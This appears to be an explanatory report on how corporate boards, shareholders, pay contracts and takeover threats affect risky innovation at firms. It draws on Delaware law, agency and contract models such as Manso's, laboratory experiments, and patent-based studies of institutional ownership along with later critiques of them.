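# Corporate Boards and Risky Innovation: Evidence from Firms and Its Bearing on AI Developers

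## What boards do and what makes an innovation risky

A company's board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and is responsible for oversight. Shareholders elect the directors, who leave daily management to the company's managers. Economists, lawyers and investors have long disagreed about how this arrangement affects innovation, especially projects that may well fail, such as a new drug or an untested technology. Some think directors and shareholders hold such projects back, some think good oversight makes them possible, and others doubt that boards determine the outcome at all.

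### The powers of a board

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its law is the usual reference point. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* requires every corporation's board to manage the company or direct its management, unless the charter provides otherwise. In practice, the board of a large company directs and rarely manages. Its tasks, according to *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law, include long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives. Directors also set the chief executive's pay, and mergers need both their approval and the shareholders'. Directors must make a good-faith effort to see that the company obeys the law, a duty that matters most when products can hurt people.

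Directors get much of their information about the company from the managers they oversee. The law accepts this dependence and fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers. But the dependence is a drawback when a board committee sets the chief executive's pay. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk, Jesse Fried and David Walker pointed out in 2002 that the chief executive controls much of the information the committee receives.

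Shareholders choose directors at an annual meeting. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the provisions that follow it, each share carries one vote and the candidates with the most votes win, unless the company has adopted other rules. The board usually nominates the candidates, and often there are only as many candidates as seats, so under the default rule a single vote in favour is enough to elect a director. Most large companies now ask for some form of majority support, according to a corporate law text on Open Casebook. A director who falls short may still stay, because both systems allow the board to reject the director's resignation, according to Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote.

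Holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove a director at any time, with or without cause. Two common devices weaken that power. A company may split its board into three classes and elect one each year, so that a new majority of shareholders needs two annual elections to take control. Shareholders can then generally remove a director early only for cause. A company may also issue supervoting shares, which carry votes out of proportion to their economic stake. At Meta, the owner of Facebook, insiders hold shares with ten votes each, and the founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controlled a majority of the votes with 13.6% of the equity, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's ruling in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024). When one person controls a majority of the votes, the board ultimately answers to that person.

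### Why courts leave business decisions alone

Directors who back a risky project that then fails face little legal risk. Under the business judgment rule, a court asks only whether the decision was a rational way to pursue the company's aims, provided that most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it and that they acted with due care and in good faith. Delaware courts find a lack of due care only in cases of gross negligence, meaning a drastic departure from what a careful director would do, and a company's charter may free its directors from paying damages even for that. Good faith requires directors to honestly believe that the decision serves the company and its shareholders.

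Hamermesh and Strine (2017), a law professor and Delaware's chief justice at the time, traced courts' deference to directors' business decisions to two concerns. Even a carefully considered decision can turn out badly, because risk and reward tend to come together in business. And judges, who are trained in law, may struggle to tell a thoughtless decision from an unlucky one. When a majority of the directors stand to gain personally, they must instead prove to the court that they dealt fairly and that the price was fair.

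A recent case shows how broad the protection is. Market Basket is a New England grocery chain with ninety stores and almost $8 billion in annual revenue. Arthur T. Demoulas ran it for most of the years after 2008, during which he, his three sisters and a family trust came to own all of it. The sisters together held a majority of the votes. Over about five years they brought three outside directors onto the five-member board, and those directors pressed Demoulas on budgets and succession. He made some encouraging remarks at a board meeting in January 2025 but did not follow through. In an email, one director gave him an A for operations, a B for distributions to the owners and a D for matters that included succession and communication. In spring 2025 the three directors heard rumours that his lieutenants were preparing a walkout like the one that had nearly bankrupted the chain in 2014. They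 suspended him and later dismissed him.

After a trial, Laster (2026), in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, upheld the board's dismissal of Demoulas because the directors honestly believed they were protecting the company and had rational grounds for the belief. The judge accepted that Demoulas was a good operator and that the directors had not acted because of any problem with the business. He also declined to predict whether the dismissal would turn out well. Under this standard, a board may lawfully remove a successful chief executive.

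The business judgment rule protects a board that votes down a promising but uncertain project as much as one that funds it, so the law alone can hardly explain why some boards are cautious and others are not. Directors also worry about their reputations, the next board election and the share price.

### One job, many shares

The usual economic account of boards starts from the agency problem, the conflict that arises when managers run a company with other people's money and have aims of their own. Barker and Chiu (2018), in *From Value Protection to Value Creation*, credit its modern form to the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who in 1976 described shareholders as principals and managers as their agents. In law, however, as Laster noted, directors and officers are not the shareholders' agents, and Delaware courts treat directors more like trustees.

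Risky projects can set a chief executive's interests against those of shareholders. Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a one in ten chance of bringing in $200 million. On average it returns $20 million, twice its cost. An investor who owns shares in a hundred companies, each with one such project, should want all the projects to go ahead, because about ten will succeed and, if the outcomes are independent, the chance that the projects lose money overall is only about 2%. But the chief executive of any one company faces a nine in ten chance that its project will fail. If failure would get the chief executive fired, it makes sense for them to turn the project down, even though this is bad for the shareholders. Economists use the term "career concerns" for a manager's fear that a failed project will bring dismissal or a damaged reputation, even if the project was a good bet.

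Some shareholders have more to lose from a failed project than an investor with a hundred holdings. Laster valued Zuckerberg's shares in Meta at about $67.6 billion, and a founder with so much in one company is more exposed to its failures than a pension fund. The agency problem can lead managers to overspend as well as to avoid risk. *Corporate Governance and Innovation* (Belloc, 2010), a survey of the research up to that date, describes how managers may spend freely on projects that raise their own prestige and do little for the owners. It also explains that small shareholders seldom prevent this because watching managers takes time and money, and someone with a tiny stake would bear the whole cost for a small share of the gain.

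Shareholders therefore leave most of the watching to the board, which researchers say has two jobs: monitoring managers and advising them on strategy. At a chain of bakeries, a director monitors when she asks why the flour bill rose by a fifth while sales stayed flat. She advises when she uses her years in the supermarket trade to explain how the chain might get supermarkets to stock its bread. The same person does both, often in the same meeting, and the two jobs can conflict, since a chief executive who expects to be judged on a doubtful project may prefer not to ask for help with it. Barker and Chiu make a related complaint about the governance standards that stock markets impose on companies. They argue that the standards aim mainly to protect value for shareholders and neglect what a firm needs to create it.

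### What can go wrong with a new idea

Much of what companies call innovation is fairly safe. Researchers distinguish exploitation, which means refining methods known to work, from exploration, which means trying unproven methods that could turn out very well or very badly. A car maker exploits when it reduces the fuel use of an existing engine and explores when it builds its first battery.

Belloc explains why exploration is hard to govern. The search may produce no new technology, or one that doesn't improve on existing technology enough to sell. The work also depends on skills that people build together over years, for one purpose, before anyone can know what gains there will be to share. No contract can specify what each person should do in every situation that might arise. The same uncertainty makes it hard for a board to judge a failure afterward, because a poor idea, careless work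 and bad luck on a good bet all look much the same.

The word "risk" also covers two things that debates about innovation often confuse. A project may fail and lose the firm's money, or it may harm people outside the firm. If a drug does nothing in its trials, the company's shareholders lose the money invested in it. By contrast, a drug that reaches the market and injures patients may even be profitable for a while. Economists use the term "externality" for an effect on others that is not included in the cost of an activity. Laster gives the standard example of a factory that can choose between a cheap process and a more expensive one that pollutes less. If it uses the cheap process, the owners keep all of the extra profit, while the damage spreads across the surrounding community.

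The argument about the investor with a hundred holdings applies only to losses of the firm's own money. Holding shares in many companies makes a failed trial easy for the investor to bear but does nothing for an injured patient. A board that encourages more exploration may therefore serve its shareholders well and still endanger outsiders. This report considers only risk to the firm's own money until the section "When the losses fall on people outside the firm".

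Externalities can also be good. When a company's research adds to general knowledge, other firms learn from it without paying, so a company has reason to do less research than would be best for society. Patents, which give an inventor the sole right to an invention for a limited time, are one remedy. Most of the evidence on boards and innovation comes from the public record that patents leave.

### Measuring innovation

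The simplest measure of innovation is what a company spends on research and development. Many companies report this figure in their accounts, but it measures effort, not results, so money spent on failed projects counts as much as money spent on successful ones. Patent counts come closer to measuring results, but they treat a trivial improvement and a breakthrough alike. Researchers therefore often use citation-weighted patents, which give a patent more weight the more often later patents cite it. In a common version, each patent scores one point plus one for every citation.

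Weighted totals can still hide the difference between exploring and exploiting. Suppose one firm has three patents with ten citations each, and another has three patents with zero, zero and thirty citations. Both score 33, but the second firm's record, with two duds and a hit, looks much more like exploration. Some researchers therefore measure the share of a firm's patents that are never cited and the share that are cited very often. If a change in governance leads a firm to explore more, both shares should rise.

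All the patent measures miss inventions that firms keep secret and much of what is new in services and business methods. They also count patents that a firm takes out mainly to block a rival. *Beyond Patents*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that patenting may indicate neither how innovative a firm is nor what its science is worth. Patent measures were widely used by then. The number of papers in Google Scholar containing the phrase "patent citation" rose from fewer than 10 in 1998 to more than 900 in 2014.

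Patent data also have a less obvious problem, called truncation. Patent offices take years to decide on an application, so the last few years of any data set are incomplete, and its newest patents have had little time to collect citations. This matters because it affects firms unequally. The mix of inventors changes over time, and a firm in a young, fast-growing field has more of its inventions in the incomplete years than a tyre maker does. *The Use and Misuse of Patent Data* (Lerner and Seru, 2022) showed that these biases can survive the popular methods of adjustment once researchers add up patents by firm, and that the biases are correlated with firm characteristics. If young technology companies tend to have a certain kind of board, researchers could mistake a gap in the data for an effect of the board.

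Firms with strict boards also differ from firms with lax ones in many other ways, so simply comparing them cannot show what effect boards have. A natural experiment addresses this problem by using an outside event, such as a new law, that affects some firms but not other, similar firms. Researchers compare how innovation changed in each group from before the event to after it. They attribute any difference between those changes to the event, assuming that innovation would otherwise have followed the same trend in both groups.

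The method does not correct for bad patent data. If a state law falls mostly on firms in one industry, and that industry's recent patents are the ones missing from the record, the law will seem to have reduced innovation even if it did not.

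## The case that boards and shareholders hold back risky ideas

Critics of strict governance argue that well-meant oversight makes managers worry more about their careers. Paying managers for results and quickly replacing a chief executive who disappoints may suit a company that repeats what it already does well. But on this view, the same practices lead managers to avoid anything that will probably fail the first time.

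### Why innovation is hard to reward

Holmström (1988), in *Agency Costs and Innovation*, listed five traits that make innovative work expensive to manage through incentives. Belloc's account includes three of them: the work is risky, hard to predict and heavily dependent on people. The other two are that the work takes a long time, with several stages between which someone may stop it, and that each project is unlike the others, so an owner has little to compare it with.

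These traits matter because an owner usually cannot see how hard a manager is working and has to judge by results. In Holmström's simplest model, the result equals the manager's effort plus luck, and the manager earns a salary plus a fixed share of the result. A larger share gives the manager a stronger reason to work but makes their income depend more on luck, and a cautious person will want compensation for that. The best share is 1/(1 + rkσ²), where r measures the manager's dislike of risk, k how steeply the cost of effort rises and σ² the variance of the luck, so an owner should pay less by results when the work is riskier. If r and k both equal 1, the best share is one half for a project with a variance of 1 and one tenth for a project with a variance of 9.

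Weak rewards for results can lead to slack, so Holmström thought that tolerance for failure had to come with closer supervision. This is difficult in large companies. Supervisors with no money at stake may go easy on subordinates who flatter them, and a company that knows this relies on rules, paperwork and verifiable measures instead of its supervisors' judgement. Funding requests must pass many layers of approval, which makes unfamiliar projects less likely to get through.

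Shareholders can also push managers away from slow projects. Investors see a company's profits but not every choice behind them, so they judge its prospects partly by recent results. A manager can improve those results by moving money from a slow project to one that pays back quickly. Investors expect this and discount strong early profits, so a company whose manager sticks with the slow project looks weaker than it is. This can happen even when the market prices shares correctly. Holmström expected the problem to be worst in large listed companies, because investors assess them continuously and they run too many activities for outsiders to tell where the money goes.

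He did not regard any of this as a mistake, because rules and routine are an efficient way to organise large-scale production. He thought a company that wants more innovation should give its innovative parts more independence. He also accepted that his starting point, that small firms seem to produce a large share of important innovations, was open to debate.

### A manager, a known method and a new one

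In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) asks what kind of contract would persuade a manager to try new methods. His model has two periods, each ending in success or failure. The manager can use a familiar method with a known chance of success or a new method with an unknown one. The new method looks worse at first, but a single success should make it look better than the familiar one.

The second period makes the first an opportunity to learn. Under a plan of exploitation, the manager uses the known method twice. Under a plan of exploration, the manager tries the new method first, keeps it if it succeeds and goes back to the known method if it fails. Write p for the known method's chance of success, q for the new method's expected chance at the outset and s for its expected chance after one success. Exploration brings at least as many successes on average if

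q ≥ p − p(s − p) / (1 + s − p).

The fraction on the right is the largest drop in the first period's chance of success that an owner should accept to find out whether the new method works.

Suppose the known method succeeds half the time, and the new method has a 40% chance of always working and otherwise never works. Using the known method in both periods yields 1.0 successes on average. Trying the new method yields 0.4 successes in the first period. In the second period, it yields another 0.4 from the cases where the new method worked, plus 0.3 from the other 60% of cases, where the manager returns to the known method. The total is 1.1, so the owner should want the manager to explore. The formula puts the threshold in this example at one third, so a new method with a 40% chance is worth trying even though it looks worse than the known one. A longer future lowers the threshold because the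 company can use a good discovery for longer. Over ten periods, any chance above one in eleven would be enough.

If the manager earns a flat wage and the board will dismiss them after a failure in the first period, they have a 40% chance of keeping the job with the new method and a 50% chance with the known one, so they pick the known one. This choice reduces the company's average number of successes by 0.1, even though the board has only done what many shareholders would ask.

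### Paying for patience

To design a better contract, an owner has to work out what the results reveal about the manager's choice. In Manso's model the owner sees only successes and failures, and the manager can also shirk, which takes no effort and succeeds less often than either method. In the example, the two plans lead to these results:

| Result over the two periods | Exploration | Known method twice |
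|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 40% | 25% |
| Success, then failure | 0% | 25% |
| Failure, then success | 30% | 25% |
| Failure, then failure | 30% | 25% |

In this example, an early success followed by a failure is the worst evidence of exploration. A new method that works once will work again, so the manager must have stayed with the known method. Even two failures are better evidence that the manager tried something new.

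Manso's best contract for exploration follows this reasoning. It includes no bonus for an early success, since that would draw the manager towards the known method, which is more likely to succeed the first time. The manager earns a bonus for two successes in a row or for a success after a failure, so someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. In the example, a manager who is sure of keeping the job and earns a bonus only for success in the second period will get it 70% of the time by exploring and 50% by staying with the known method.

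Sometimes the owner should even pay the manager for an early failure. This can happen when switching to the new method raises the chance of an early failure by a larger factor than it raises the chance of two successes. In the example, the chance of an early failure rises from 50% to 60%, a factor of 1.2, while the chance of two successes rises from 25% to 40%, a factor of 1.6. A bonus for two successes is therefore cheaper, and the manager gets nothing for failing except a second chance.

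Companies already have ways to write such contracts, though critics of executive pay dislike several of them. A stock option lets a manager buy shares at a set price, so it pays off only if the share price rises above that. Options that vest late, meaning that the manager cannot use them for some years, reward late success. If the shares fall early on, the board can reprice the options by lowering the set price, which gives a manager who has failed once a reason to keep trying. A golden parachute is a promised payment to an executive who loses the job. Managers can also be entrenched, or hard to dismiss, because the board is friendly or because shareholders are scattered and have little reason to intervene. Manso warned that rules against these practices might reduce innovation, but left later research to measure how much the practices contribute to it.

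The promise of patience also has to be believable. When an owner wants the known method, a series of short contracts works as well as one long contract. For exploration, Manso found that short contracts cost the owner more, and that they fail if the new method takes much more effort than the known one. This is a problem for shareholders who elect directors every year and can usually remove them at any time, because a new board may not feel bound by its predecessor's patience. He also cites a survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, published in 2005, in which a majority of financial executives said they would pass up a profitable project to avoid missing the current quarter's earnings forecast.

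Managers may doubt a promise to tolerate failure even when their superiors mean it. Bank of America set aside 25 branches for experiments with new services and gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30%. In the first year, only 10% of the experiments failed. The team's leader explained that they were still trying to win the bank's acceptance and that too many failures would lose it.

Venture capital looks like a counterexample, because venture capitalists hold large stakes in young companies and watch them closely, yet much innovation comes from those companies. Manso replied that their practices resemble his contract. Founders usually earn little until the company is sold or goes public. The fund's managers take most of their pay as a share of the gains, which gives them a reason to keep projects alive even after it would be efficient to stop. If he is right, the damage to exploration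 comes from how owners react to early failure, and close monitoring alone need not cause it.

### A test with lemonade stands

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, avoided comparing companies that differ in many ways by assigning contracts at random in laboratory experiments. Most of the 379 subjects ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, the price, and the drink's colour, sugar and lemon content. A letter from the previous manager described a recipe that had worked well in the business district and mentioned that the manager had never tried another location. The school was the most profitable location but needed a very different recipe, so subjects who moved there without changing much else did worse than before.

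The subjects worked under one of five contracts, with 100 francs of the game's currency worth a dollar:

| Contract | Terms | Share ending at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 50 francs a round | 60% |
| Profit share | Half the profits of all 20 rounds | 40% |
| Exploration | Half the profits of the last 10 rounds only | 80% |
| Exploration with termination | As above, but the game ends after round 10 if profits so far are below 800 francs | 45% |
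| Termination with a golden parachute | As above, plus 250 francs if the game ends early | 65% |

Subjects with a profit share mostly refined the old recipe. In the first ten rounds, they chose a location other than the business district about half the time, compared with 82% for subjects on the exploration contract. Subjects on a fixed wage had nothing to lose by exploring, but they put less work into it than the exploration group. They spent 24 seconds on each decision, compared with 31, and fewer of them kept careful notes. The exploration group also earned the highest average profits, so its early experiments did not cost the imaginary owner money overall.

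People might infer the right strategy from their contract, since an offer to overlook early losses suggests that early losses are worthwhile. Ederer and Manso tested this by showing 70 more subjects both the profit-share and exploration contracts and letting a die roll decide which one each person got. The gap remained, with 69% of the exploration group and 39% of the profit-share group ending at the school.

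The results on termination are less secure. The figures of 45% and 65% leave out subjects whose game ended early, who made up 18% of the group without a parachute and 27% of the group with one. When Ederer and Manso counted everyone's location after ten rounds, the threat of termination still lowered the share at the school, but the parachute's advantage was small enough that it could have been due to chance. They also set the 800-franc target low enough to reach without exploring, and they acknowledged that the harm from termination depends on that choice. If reaching the target had required a new strategy, the threat might have encouraged subjects to look for one.

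A second game, with 30 subjects, closely matches the worked example above. Subjects could prospect for gold on a mountain that paid off half the time or on one that paid off either every time or never. When the uncertain mountain had a 35% chance of being the good kind, just above the threshold of one third, 9 of the 30 subjects tried it first under a profit share and 24 did under an exploration contract. When the chance was only 5%, more than half of the subjects under the exploration contract did nothing in the first round, and the owner's expected profit was 59 units, compared with 76 under a profit share. An owner gains from patience only when the new idea has a reasonable chance of working.

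The experiment shows that the form of a contract can change how much people explore. But unlike executives, the subjects earned $24 on average for about an hour's work and had no career or reputation to protect. The lemonade game also contained a better strategy that subjects could find by exploring, and a real company can't count on one existing. Evidence on whether the form of a contract also changes what companies do is in "How pay and the threat of dismissal change managers' risk-taking".

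### What a chief executive tells a strict board

Boards also give advice, and a strict board can end up giving worse advice because the chief executive tells it less. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) models a company that faces an unusual decision, such as whether to enter a new line of business. The directors often depend on the chief executive for information, and they give better advice when the chief executive shares it. But a better informed board is also more likely to take over the decision, and the chief executive likes being in charge and favours a somewhat different project from the one shareholders would choose.

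Chief executives expect to lose more control under a more independent board, because independent directors are more willing to intervene. The chief executive tells the board everything until its independence passes a certain level, and then tells it nothing. Suppose the head of a bakery chain wants to sell frozen bread to supermarkets. A director who knows the supermarket trade could improve the plan, but only after seeing that the trial run lost money. A friendly board would help fix the plan, but a strict one might cancel it, so the chief executive keeps the trial results from a strict board. Its directors can then neither advise nor monitor well.

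Adams and Ferreira conclude that friendly boards are best only in some cases, depending on how much the chief executive cares about control. A chief executive who cares little will share information even with a fully independent board, so shareholders should choose one. If the chief executive cares more, a somewhat friendlier board is best. If the chief executive cares a great deal, a board friendly enough to hear the truth would hardly monitor at all, so shareholders do better with full independence and a secretive chief executive, unless the directors have too few other ways of finding things out.

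This argument weakens when directors can get information without relying on the chief executive. Adams and Ferreira expected a board's friendliness to the chief executive to matter less after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American law that requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial statements. They also discussed countries such as Germany, where one board manages and another supervises, so a chief executive can seek advice without informing the people who might intervene. The supervisors then know less, however.

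### Cautious directors and the projects they refuse

Other chief executives overspend on expansion, which economists call empire building. Gregor and Michaeli (2024), in *Board Bias, Information, and Investment Efficiency*, asked what kind of board suits a company with such a chief executive. In their model, directors can easily judge a routine project, but the chief executive controls how the company gathers evidence on a novel one, for example by designing the market test. She cannot lie about the result, but she can make the test so easy that good projects pass and some bad ones do too.

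Suppose projects range in value from a loss of $10 million to a gain of $10 million, with every value equally likely, and the chief executive wants any project that loses no more than $4 million. She designs a test that all such projects pass. They are worth $3 million on average, so a neutral board, which wants any project it expects to be profitable, approves them all, including those that lose money. A mildly cautious board that requires an expected gain of $2 million also approves them all, but it turns down routine projects worth $1 million. A board that requires $5 million forces her to tighten the test until only profitable projects pass, since those average $5 million. But that board also rejects every routine project worth less than $5 million.

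Shareholders should therefore choose either a neutral board or a very cautious one. If a fifth of the projects in the example are routine, the best board demands about $4.7 million rather than $5 million. The lower demand saves some good routine projects, and the novel projects it lets in lose at most about $0.6 million. If half the projects are routine, the neutral board is best, and novel projects that lose up to $4 million go ahead. In both cases the best board approves too many novel projects.

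This result fits badly with the claim that boards hold back risky ideas. The company does lose good projects because of the board's caution, but mainly familiar ones. In the example, a board would block profitable novel projects only if it demanded more than $5 million. Gregor and Michaeli also found that a board would not need this bias if it could commit in advance to a higher hurdle for novel projects than for routine ones. However, the model assumes an over-eager chief executive, so it offers little evidence about a company whose chief executive is afraid to fail.

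### When the threat of dismissal helps

Even with a timid manager, tolerating early failure is not always the cheapest way to get exploration. In Manso's model, the threat of dismissal after an early failure discourages shirking but also pushes the manager towards the known method. Which effect matters more depends on how much extra effort the new method takes. If it takes much more, the manager is tempted to fall back on the known method, and the threat raises the pay needed to encourage exploration. If it takes relatively little more, the main temptation is to do nothing, and the threat lets the owner get exploration for less pay. In that case, the owner may do best to dismiss managers more readily than the prospects for the second period alone would justify.

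The model also assumes that the owner sees only successes and failures. Manso noted that an owner with even imperfect evidence of what the manager did should base part of the manager's pay on it. A board that understands the work could then reward a manager for a well-run experiment that failed, and dismiss one who never ran the experiment.

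## The case that oversight makes risky innovation possible

Defenders of oversight make two separate claims. The first is that managers would rather not experiment when nobody watches them, so pressure from owners produces innovation. The second is that managers are willing to take risks but fear that people will mistake bad luck for bad judgement, so boards and owners who understand the business can protect them when a good experiment fails. Both claims predict more innovation under closer oversight, but they call for different kinds of oversight.

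### Managers who prefer a quiet life

The economist John Hicks suggested in 1935 that the best thing about monopoly profits is a quiet life. Economists later applied the idea to managers, who may avoid effort and hard decisions, including risky projects, when nobody watches them.

*Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) studied what happened when the law made managers harder to replace. In a hostile takeover, a buyer gains control of a company against its board's wishes, and the managers often lose their jobs. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. For three to five years after buying a large stake, a buyer could not merge with the company or sell its assets unless the board had agreed beforehand. Buyers in the 1980s often borrowed heavily and repaid the debt by selling parts of the company, so the laws made many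 takeovers difficult to finance.

These laws apply to companies incorporated in the state that passes them, wherever their factories are. A Delaware company's factory in New York faces the same local economy as a California company's factory there, but only the Delaware company gained protection when Delaware passed its law in 1988. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared factories this way at roughly 1,000 manufacturing companies from 1976 to 1995.

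In a typical year, the companies closed or sold about 9% of their plants, and 6% to 7% of their plants were new. After a law passed, both rates fell by about two percentage points in protected companies. Production workers' wages rose by about 1% and office workers' by about 4%. Productivity fell by about one percentile in the industry rankings, and the return on capital, which averaged 21%, fell by nearly one percentage point.

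The companies did not grow, which counts against the idea that most managers expand their companies when they can. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager instead avoids trouble. Closing an old plant may mean a fight with a union, opening a new one means finding a project and learning a new business, and paying higher wages helps avoid conflict with staff.

The timing supports this reading, because closures, wages and productivity showed no clear change in the year before a law passed, and the fall in productivity was largest two or more years afterward. The evidence for a fall in the return on capital is weaker, because that fall nearly disappeared when Bertrand and Mullainathan allowed large and small plants to follow different trends. Later critics have also questioned research that relies on state takeover laws (see "What takeovers, activist investors and stock listing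 do to research").

However, a company can open a new plant to make an old product, so a new plant does not necessarily mean a new invention. Bertrand and Mullainathan also acknowledged that managers worried about their reputations might avoid projects that would reveal how able they are. The fall in plant openings is therefore consistent with either career concerns or laziness.

### Owners who can recognise bad luck

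Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales (2013), in *Innovation and Institutional Ownership*, tried to distinguish between the two explanations by looking at institutional investors, such as pension funds, mutual funds and insurers, which hold shares for others. A large institution has the resources to study a company closely, and what it learns may protect a manager when profits look bad.

Suppose half of all chief executives are worth $1 million a year to their company and the other half are worth nothing, and an executive doesn't know which kind she is. A routine project reveals nothing about her ability, so she earns the average, $500,000. A new product succeeds 80% of the time under an able executive and 20% of the time under a weak one. After a success, there is an 80% chance that she is able, so employers will pay her $800,000. After a failure, that chance is 20%, and she does better to move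 to an industry where nobody can judge her, which is worth $400,000 to her after the cost of moving.

On average she earns $600,000 if she tries the new product, $100,000 more than from routine work, so she will try it only if the extra effort costs her less than $100,000. If a large investor follows the work closely enough to learn whether she is able, an able executive earns $1 million even if the product fails, and a weak one leaves and earns $400,000. The average rises to $700,000, so she will accept up to $200,000 worth of effort. Most of the gain comes from able executives who no longer have to leave after bad luck.

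In this model, the investor can learn about the manager's ability only if the manager tries something new, and only an investor with a large enough stake finds it worthwhile to learn this.

The explanations make opposite predictions about competition, so it can be used to test them against each other. If rivals quickly copy new products, even good managers fail more often. If the chances of success in the example fall to 60% and 15%, an unwatched executive who tries the product averages $550,000, while a watched one still averages $700,000. The investor's attention is then worth $150,000 to her instead of $100,000. Under the quiet-life argument, pressure from investors should add little in a competitive industry, because managers there already have to work hard to avoid bankruptcy.

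### Patents and dismissals at American companies

Aghion and colleagues followed 803 listed American companies from 1991 to 1999, in which institutions owned an average of 45.5% of shares. At the same level of past research spending, companies with ten percentage points more institutional ownership had about 7% more citation-weighted patents, or 188 instead of 176 for the average company, so they were getting more from the same research. Research spending rose much less with institutional ownership.

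The average of 176 is high because a few companies patented heavily, while the median company had only 7. The link also appeared only once institutions owned about a quarter of the shares.

Aghion and colleagues then checked three predictions on which the explanations disagree:

| Test | Prediction if investors push lazy managers | Prediction if investors protect good managers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
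| Link between ownership and patents where competition is strong | Weaker | Stronger | Stronger: 9% more patents for ten points of ownership, against 2% where competition is weak |
| The same link where managers are safer from takeover | Stronger | Weaker | Weaker |
| Dismissal of the chief executive after profits fall | At least as likely with more institutional ownership | Less likely with more institutional ownership | Less likely |

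The dismissal test used about 250 large companies between 1988 and 1995. Chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs after a fall in profits, but the link was about four fifths weaker where institutions held more than a quarter of the shares. Voluntary departures showed no such pattern. Because all three results matched the second prediction, Aghion and colleagues favoured career concerns over laziness as the explanation.

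Inattentive owners might also dismiss fewer people after a bad year, and in Manso's model even patience that comes from inattention can encourage exploration. Differences between types of institution help rule out this explanation. Investors with very broad holdings who seldom trade have the least reason to study any one company. They owned about 25% of the shares, and their ownership had no link with patents. Ten percentage points more ownership by institutions with a few large, lasting stakes was associated with about 13% more patents, and the same increase for institutions that trade often was associated with about 17% more.

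The result for frequent traders is surprising, since critics blame them for short-term thinking. Aghion and colleagues suggested that an investor needs either a voice in the company or a credible threat to sell. Evidence from a 1992 change in American rules fits the idea that voice matters. The change let large groups of shareholders discuss a company's management without first filing a detailed report. Ten more percentage points of ownership by investors other than the broad, passive ones was associated with 10% more patents before the change and 17% more afterward. The evidence for this increase is weaker than for the main result.

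Competition has a different effect on costs than on patents. *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* examined companies covered by the same kind of takeover law that Bertrand and Mullainathan used. Operating performance fell significantly, and wages, overheads and input costs rose, only in industries with little competition, as the quiet-life argument predicts. This is compatible with the finding on patents, because managers may well be slack in sheltered industries and more worried about a failed project in competitive ones.

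### Does ownership cause innovation?

Institutions may simply buy shares in companies that they expect to innovate. To test whether institutional ownership itself affects innovation, Aghion and colleagues used membership of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, as an instrument. An instrument here is something that changes institutional ownership but affects innovation in no other way. Funds that copy the index must buy a company that joins it, and managers whose clients compare them with the index have a reason to buy it too. Standard & Poor's, which runs the index, said that including a company was not an opinion on its investment potential.

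Membership in the S&P 500 was associated with about nine percentage points more institutional ownership. When Aghion and colleagues used only the part of institutional ownership that membership predicted, its estimated link with patents was about four times as large as in their original estimate. They thought the original estimate had missed part of the effect because of errors in the ownership data or institutions' preference for companies that were temporarily doing badly. But such a large increase might also mean that membership affects patents in ways other than through institutional ownership.

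They noted that the index favours companies that have recently grown large, and that a company whose shares have soared may be about to produce more patents anyway. The link between ownership and patents remained after they took the previous three years' share returns into account. They also noted that patents rose within two or three years of a company joining the index, which seems fast for new research. They answered that research-heavy companies have many ideas they have not yet patented, as Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory did in the 1970s with the computer mouse.

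Later work has cast further doubt on the instrument. Bennett, Stulz and Wang (2020), in *Does Joining the S&P 500 Index Hurt Firms?*, found that companies change their pay, investment and financial policies after joining the index. Any of these changes could affect patents independently of the new shareholders.

The *Robustness Report on "Innovation and Institutional Ownership"* is more damaging. It reproduced the original results and then changed the controls. Aghion and colleagues had used each company's earlier patenting to account for lasting differences between companies, whereas the report compared each company with itself over time. In this comparison, joining the index was associated with slightly lower institutional ownership, if it had any effect at all. The report also controlled for year-to-year changes in each sector, which should account for some of the gaps in recent patent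 data that Lerner and Seru described. The positive link between ownership and innovation held up in only 22% of the checks.

Index membership may also bring the wrong kind of owner for Aghion and colleagues' argument, which depends on investors who study the company. Aghion and colleagues had found a small increase in owners other than the broad, passive ones. But Gormley and Kim (2026), in *Do Index Funds Monitor? Revisited*, found that joining an index does not change how much of a company active funds own, and that index funds mostly replace other institutions that manage less money.

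The competition and dismissal tests do not depend on the index, so these objections do not apply to them. But investors who are good at spotting able managers could produce the same results without influencing anyone. They would hold companies that innovate more and see less reason to replace a chief executive after one bad year.

### Funding a gamble in steps

Institutional investors usually have no board seat, but venture capitalists, who fund young companies, and private-equity firms, which buy established ones, often do. Their directors can see how a project is going and decide whether it gets more money, so these investors can afford to fund some projects that are unlikely to succeed.

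Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a 4% chance of bringing in $200 million. It returns $8 million on average, so a board that must commit all the money at once should turn it down. Now suppose the company can first build a prototype for $1 million, that one prototype in five works, and that no project succeeds if its prototype fails. The board pays the remaining $9 million only if the prototype works, so it spends $2.8 million on average and makes an average profit of $5.2 million. Investors call this staged financing.

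Staged funding depends on directors who can interpret the early results. If they still fund one project in five but abandon half of the projects that would have succeeded, the average gain falls to $1.2 million. A founder may also choose a safe prototype if one bad result will end the funding. The board therefore has to decide how bad the results can get before it stops funding.

Tian and Wang (2014), in *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, studied venture-backed companies that later went public. They measured each investor's tolerance for failure by how long it had kept funding earlier companies that it eventually wrote off. Companies with more tolerant investors were significantly more innovative, as measured by the number and impact of their patents. Tolerance mattered most for ventures with a high risk of failure.

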